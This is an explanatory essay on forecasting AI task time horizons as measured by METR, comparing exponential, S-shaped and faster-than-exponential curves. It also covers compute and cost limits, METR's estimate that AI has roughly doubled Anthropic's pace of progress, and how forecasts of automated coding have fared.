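The table shows an example of each curve. All three pass through 40 hours in November 2026, when the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 400 hours, and the fastest curve has an n of 6.6.

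| Curve | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 | May 2027 | Nov 2027 | Nov 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 3.4 h | 40 h | 115 h | 240 h | 380 h |
| Exponential | 4.0 h | 40 h | 127 h | 400 h | 4,100 h |
| Faster than exponential | 5.5 h | 40 h | 142 h | 690 h | 115,000 h |

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, contains all three curves' values for that month. On each curve, AI reaches a month of work in seven to nine months. But it reaches a year of work (2,000 hours) in 20 months on the exponential, in 15 on the fastest curve, and never on the S-shaped curve.

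In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits to the 11 frontier models in their data. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two fit poorly. But hyperbolic growth is so extreme that its poor fit does not rule out a gentler acceleration. If growth had been hyperbolic, the roughly ten doublings METR observed in six years would have begun with one that took three years and ended with one that took about two days. Kwa and colleagues note that a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, can be arbitrarily close to a plain exponential. They left it out because 11 models are too few to support extra parameters.

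METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In the example above, raising the ceiling from 400 hours to 4,000 changes the horizon for November 2025 only from 3.4 hours to 3.9, a difference far too small for METR to detect. This is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

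### A turning point in June 2025?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper.

An S-shaped curve is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. In TH1, METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before the turning point, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released shortly after it. Doubling these gives an implied ceiling of about 3 to 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that at 4 hours and 49 minutes, and METR had posted this result seven weeks before the date on the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours, and the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is also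 above the ceiling.

The early turning point comes largely from how Ge and colleagues fitted the curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimized the squared error in minutes. A 20-minute error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of nearly three hours adds 400 to the total error, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is five minutes, adds only about 30. The curve therefore mostly follows the last few models, whose horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes each month.

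Their second model is more interesting. It splits a model's ability into two parts that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

B is the base model's ability, which comes from pretraining and other training that does not target reasoning. R is the contribution of reasoning and applies only to models trained to reason. Both follow S-shaped curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their model's forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

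Models released since then have had longer time horizons than either the old exponential or the two-part model predicts. At the old pace of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's three hours to between ten and eleven hours in November 2026, and the two-part model predicts less than that. Kinniment and colleagues found about 40 hours. Many of the human times in their new task suite are estimates, but those estimates would have to be almost four times too long to bring the result down to the old exponential, and longer still to bring it below.

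Ge and colleagues also reported that their curves had smaller errors than METR's:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-shaped curve | 27 |
| Two parts, both S-shaped | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 |

These numbers are little help in choosing between the curves. The two-part exponential becomes METR's curve if γ₂ is zero, so a fit that minimized this error would have an error no larger than METR's. The two-part exponential's error is instead more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the agents' successes and failures, not to the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters.

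The failed prediction does not refute Ge and colleagues' general argument. They prove that if the contributions of several technologies multiply together, and each follows an S-shaped curve with a later turning point than the last, the product keeps growing until the final one levels off. A steady trend may therefore depend on a new technology arriving whenever an old one levels off. Reasoning arrived in time, but METR's chart is no evidence that the next technology will. The argument's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome, since one can attribute continued growth to another breakthrough. It becomes a forecast only when someone names the technologies and says when each will level off, as Ge and colleagues did for reasoning.

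### Limits on computing power and money

Horizons and developers' use of computing power have both grown exponentially over the same period. Kwa and colleagues estimated that training compute grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, and doubted that there was capacity for many more such increases within five years. They expected this limit to slow horizon growth somewhat, though more investment in better algorithms would partly compensate.

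Training compute grew 10,000-fold while the horizon doubled about ten times, so each doubling of the horizon came with about a 2.4-fold increase in compute. At that ratio, raising the horizon from 40 hours to a year of work would take about 150 times as much compute. If the price per unit of compute stayed the same, the cost of a $500 million training run would rise to $75 billion. If compute keeps growing three- to fourfold a year, a 150-fold increase would take about four years, more than twice the 20 months expected from the recent trend.

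So the growth of horizons will slow unless they keep growing faster relative to compute than they did before 2025. They have done so recently. A fourfold annual increase in compute is a doubling every six months, while METR's latest horizons double every 3.6 months. Much of the growth must come from something else, such as better algorithms or the shift of compute toward reinforcement learning, which *METR Time Horizons* forecasts will run out by 2027.

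The effect of a compute slowdown depends on how much of the growth in time horizons comes from compute. Suppose half comes from compute and half from better algorithms. If compute then grows half as fast, the horizon's growth rate falls by a quarter, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.8 months. If compute stops growing, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months. The true effect would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

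The cost of running agents could also limit growth. Most successful runs in METR's 2025 data cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay for the same task, so developers could spend much more on each run and still keep it cheaper than the expert. But Ord argues that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computing power while they work. If so, developers have already been narrowing that cost gap.

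If each doubling of task length tripled the cost of a run but only doubled the cost of a person, an agent that costs a tenth as much as a person on one-hour tasks would cost the same as a person on tasks of about 50 hours. Cheaper computing and more efficient models raise that break-even length. METR checks that models have a large enough budget to show what they can do, so its horizons could keep growing after the longest tasks had become too expensive to delegate. The length of tasks worth delegating, which matters for forecasting effects on jobs, would then grow more slowly than METR's horizons.

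### Tasks of any length

Kwa and colleagues also give a reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) that succeeds at least half the time on every task that expert humans can do, however long, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential is finite on every date, so if such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

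In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes how this could happen gradually. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. Each doubling of task length would then add less difficulty than the last. Nguyen and Fithian have already found one stretch of METR's scale where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, though it covers only tasks of two to 30 minutes.

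If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. When the first takes 3.6 months, the total is

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

The infinite-horizon argument is logically sound but has limited use for forecasting. It depends on AGI arriving, which is much of what forecasters want to predict. It also doesn't establish when growth must stop being exponential, since horizons could follow an exponential until the year AGI arrives and then jump. The argument therefore helps predict when AI will do a month of work only if growth departs from the exponential before horizons reach one month.

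The practical difference may also be smaller than "infinite" makes it sound. Hardly any task that one person can do takes longer than a 40-year career, which is about 80,000 hours of work, or 11 doublings above 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a plain exponential reaches that length in early 2030.

An infinite horizon also requires more than matching a typical expert. METR's baseliners had a measured horizon of only an hour and a half, because they often failed or gave up. An AI that failed or gave up as often would have the same horizon.

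### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could also speed up its own development. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring a one-month horizon sooner. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to find out directly whether this had started.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the estimate for 11 weeks, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI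 companies give it free use of their models.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, applies to well-specified tasks. The published evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
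| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look slower by comparison. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index (AECI) contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. That would make AECI more relevant to METR's time horizons but less relevant to AI progress in general.

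The estimate also depends on a short period with one unusual model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress sped up. The speedup is 1.86-fold if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The newest internal models, which METR could include, make that reading harder to defend.

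*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a pace about 1.7 times what it would be without AI's help. A 1.9-fold pace is 0.9 above normal, and 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7.

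Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company did not want its confidential information to help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted parts include the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI and the analysis of what might hold progress back, so readers cannot check METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

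The finding still has some value despite the redactions, because METR could publish its main conclusions and had to disclose where they relied on hidden evidence. The public evidence from AECI alone would support something like "faster, by an uncertain amount". The stronger claim that AI is the main cause relies on METR's judgment.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

If the pace of growth doubles once and then holds steady, growth is still exponential, with a doubling time half as long. Growth is faster than exponential only if the pace keeps rising. In a July 2026 discussion for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham considered a model of whether AI's help with research could become strong enough to sustain itself.

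The outcome depends on a race. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement is harder to find:

next doubling time = last doubling time × (increase in research needed / increase in research speed)

If the next doubling needs 40% more research than the last one and AI has made research 60% faster, the next doubling takes 1.4/1.6 as long, or an eighth less time. If AI has made research only 20% faster, it takes a sixth longer.

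In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to three times as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress per year, and compute's contribution stays at one, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four.

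Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation multiplies several uncertain guesses, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down.

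Cotra's reasoning also shows how the acceleration could fade. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, while ideas run out sooner because researchers are finding them faster. AI therefore has to help more every month to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra expects that it will, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow again even without a compute shortage.

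In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Naam's evidence of slow growth on real tasks inside OpenAI is consistent with METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks at one company. AI could speed up the research that improves scores on well-specified tasks long before it can handle messy ones.

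### What the next models could show

The clearest difference between the three curves is in how long successive doublings take. With the same assumptions as in the earlier table, the next three would take:

| Growth in the horizon | S-shaped | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 hours | 3.8 months | 3.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 80 to 160 hours | 4.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months |
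| 160 to 320 hours | 8.4 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |

A ceiling near 400 hours would be visible by the third doubling, provided METR still had enough tasks that the best models failed. A higher ceiling would take longer to become visible. The gentle acceleration in the last column would be much harder to detect. After three doublings, it would be only a month and a half ahead of the exponential, which is less than half a doubling. Errors in the human completion times for month-long tasks could easily be larger than this lead.

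Forecasters could get an earlier signal from how success rates change with task length. If Todd is right that planning skills carry over to longer tasks, success rates should stop falling as tasks get longer. A model that completed 70% of one-week tasks and 65% of one-month tasks would be close to an infinite 50% horizon, whatever the earlier trend. If a ceiling is near, new models should get better at tasks of a few days but still fail nearly all tasks of several months. To be sure of either pattern, METR would need measurements of how long humans take on these tasks.

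Repeating the Anthropic assessment in late 2027 would test the feedback argument more directly. If AI's help is compounding, AECI should be rising much faster than twice its old rate, and other developers' models should show a similar change. If AECI were still rising at about twice its old rate, growth would be exponential with a shorter doubling time. If AECI returned to its old rate while compute kept growing, that would suggest the Mythos models were a one-time jump. If progress slowed only after compute growth did, limited inputs would better explain the slowdown.

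## Forecasts built on the trend and how they have fared

A prediction that horizons will reach a month in 2027 is not yet a prediction about jobs or research. To get from one to the other, a forecaster picks a target length H that stands for something like "AI can replace a programmer", works out when the horizon h will reach it, and adds a delay L for anything else that has to happen first:

wait = D × log₂(H/h) + L

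METR estimates h and the doubling time D, but the forecaster chooses H and L. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's trend to a target length. Another estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, then added time for AI to gain the other abilities it would need at a real company.

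### Targets from 80 hours to three years

Kwa and colleagues thought a horizon of tens of hours would be enough for AI to automate a substantial part of AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought an "automated coder" would need a much longer horizon, with a median estimate of three years at 80% success. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the pace Kokotajlo assumed. Nobody had measured how a one-year horizon relates to a developer's willingness to lay off its engineers.

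Cotra suggested in March 2026 that an 80-hour horizon might be enough. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but several people can split up a month-long project, and projects that take years of labor are nearly always split up. If AI managers could divide any project into 80-hour pieces and keep good records, agents with an 80-hour horizon could work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, which would require a horizon of about 330 hours.

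Going from 80 hours to three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 6.2 doublings. That is almost two years of progress at 3.6 months per doubling, and over three and a half years at seven months.

It is also unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work alone or would need a manager, since METR's tasks at the time involved no collaboration. Cotra thinks very few tasks are intrinsically even a year long, and Cotra's best candidate is a mathematician struggling with one hard conjecture. Tom Cunningham of METR has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A project that would take one person 36 months but twelve people five months would then count as a five-month task.

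The target also depends on the kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% success, Greenblatt expected a horizon of hours or days. Cotra notes that agents had already written a C compiler and ported a large game to a different system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. AI could therefore reach a three-year horizon on some software tasks long before any company could do without its engineers.

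### Why doubling the horizon does not double automation

Suppose a task takes a programmer eight hours alone. With an agent, the programmer spends half an hour on instructions, an hour checking the result and 45 minutes repairing each of four failures, or four and a half hours in total. An agent with twice the horizon might fail only twice, but in more complicated ways that take 70 minutes each to repair. The programmer would then need three hours and 50 minutes, and would get through only 17% more work even though the horizon had doubled. Even if the agent never failed, the programmer would still spend an hour and a half on instructions and checking.

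These numbers are invented, and Kwa's note for METR explains how to replace them with real ones. For tasks of a given length and an AI with a given horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand. They would need screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools, which are much richer data than a list of successes and failures.

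Checking may be the hardest part to speed up. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October 2026 study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. If reviewers are already fully occupied, a longer time horizon mainly adds to the work waiting for review.

### "Where's my ten minute AGI?"

In 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI raised the related question of why billions of people still write their own emails. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and language models can draft them faster than anyone. Some people may not realize what AI can do, but Epoch AI thought limits of the AI systems themselves mattered more.

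One criticism is that a horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu roughly calculated that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days at chess, but nobody would have concluded that they could do a day of office work. Epoch AI adds that work people can do remotely makes up only about 35% of tasks in the US economy, and software work makes up a smaller share.

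Reliability is another limit, because real work often needs high success rates, and horizons are far shorter at those rates. Many of METR's human baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, so their failures don't show that a lower success rate is good enough. However, Epoch AI says it doesn't know what success rate most work requires, which weakens this part of the argument.

The last explanation is that real tasks come in bundles. Epoch AI's author went through some emails received over the previous year and asked what had kept AI from answering them. To reply to a message about a job, an AI would have to know whether the author wanted it and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a conversation, it would have to know what people had said. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it every conversation would mean recording people for much of the day, which raises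 privacy problems.

Epoch AI also describes the tempting but absurd argument that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, since every long task consists of one-second steps. The argument fails because whoever does each step needs to know what came before and what the step is for. Cotra's argument about 80-hour pieces has the same form but is more plausible, because a two-week assignment can come with a proper explanation. The choice of target therefore depends partly on how long a piece of work must be before someone can hand it over without losing too much context.

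Bundling seems to be the strongest of the three explanations, because it would hold back automation even if AI did each task perfectly. It also fits where agents later caught on, which was coding, because a programmer's context is mostly in files that an agent can read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. For other work, bundling adds to the delay L, and a longer horizon does little to shorten that delay. Epoch AI did not dispute the doubling time, which it considered more important than the one-hour figure.

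### How much one assumption moves the date

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their assumptions. The model estimates the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach a target time horizon, then simulates how fast effective compute will grow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point.

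One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes in February 2026, which is 10.7 doublings short of Kokotajlo's one-year target. If the next doubling takes four months, the target date depends on how the later ones change:

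| Each doubling takes | Total wait | One-year horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | May 2028 |
| The same time | 43 months | September 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 71 months | January 2032 |

The full model's range is wider, probably because it also includes an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power. If many doublings remain when growth slows, they could take decades.

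By August 2026 the model's authors had lost some confidence in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it has "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which give

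5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32 adds less than four months, so the choice of target matters far less than it does with horizons. But the starting point matters more. METR's own study of developers suggested an uplift of at most 1.2, though METR thought that was too low, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

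Extrapolating time horizons, uplift or AI companies' revenue gave Lifland and colleagues similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. Their median dates for an automated coder still moved a lot in a few months:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

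Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070. In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their new extrapolations relied mainly on reported uplift, the share of research tasks that AI automates, and estimates of AI's research judgment, and much less on time horizons.

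### Predictions of METR's own measure

On the narrower question of how long METR's measured horizons would be, forecasters have mostly been too cautious. The table extends the March 2025 trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, at the 212 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues estimated:

| Date | March 2025 trend | METR's measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 1.7 h | 2.3 h | 1.4 |
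| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.4 h | 4.8 h | 2.0 |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.0 h | 12 h | 3.9 |
| November 2026 (GPT-6 Astra and others) | 7.8 h | about 40 h | 5 |

The measurements come from three task suites, so the change of tasks may explain part of the last two ratios. But the gap had already reached a factor of two within TH1. In January 2026, Kwa still counted the long-run slope and the forecast of a one-month horizon around 2030 among the things the 2025 paper had done well. Ten months later, the 2030 date looked more than two years too late.

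A four-month doubling time, the middle of the 2025 paper's range for growth since 2024, would instead have given a forecast of about 36 hours for November 2026, very close to the result. But few models supported that range, so it was reasonable at the time to prefer the longer record. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, written after more models had followed the faster trend, correctly projected week-long tasks by late 2026.

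People at METR did not foresee the pace either. In late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was under three hours, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on how long it would be at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. They also thought METR might have too few long tasks to report a figure.

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Faisal's figure of about a work week, or 40 hours, is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's first forecast and well below the revised guess. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five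 months at the recent pace, so the revision was probably too high. However, Cotra was guessing about tasks like those in TH1.1, and METR measured the week-long horizon on TH2.

The forecasters may still have been well calibrated, since a result at someone's 80th percentile should turn up fairly often, and so should an event with a 29% chance. The poll and Cotra's forecast are also not independent misses, because both started from the same trend. Sceptics who expected METR's measure itself to level off did much worse. The S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues fitted had a ceiling of a few hours, which Opus 4.5 had passed before their paper appeared.

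### Predictions about work and research

Other sceptics expected the benchmark trend to continue while AI's performance on real work fell further behind. Their forecasts have fared better, as two assessments of the AI 2027 scenario show. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative forecasts with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%. Naam compared the scenario's horizons with AI's performance on internal work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as those on OpenAI's work and 114 times as long as those on Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings. An 80% threshold is harsh if some requests are impossible, but that effect would have to be very large to close the gap.

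OpenAI's own goals are similarly hard to score. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That fits a measured horizon of about a week. But according to Udinmwen's account of the company's November data, agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. These claims can both be true, because the intern works under direction and on well-defined tasks. The agents are still useful, since some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for them.

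In METR's trial with experienced developers, AI tools slowed work by 19% in early 2025 and sped it up by about 20% a year later, while task horizons grew several-fold.

The best evidence that the trend can predict effects outside the benchmark comes from AI research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace at about the point where Kwa and colleagues had expected AI to automate a substantial part of the work. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its public offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR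 found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how far the prediction has come true for the rest of research.

METR's staff were more cautious about what would follow. In April 2026, their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would start that year ranged from under 1% to about 10%, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). These forecasts will be hard to grade at the end of December because the doubled pace at Anthropic could be the start of such an explosion or a one-time gain, and it may take another year of measurements to tell which.
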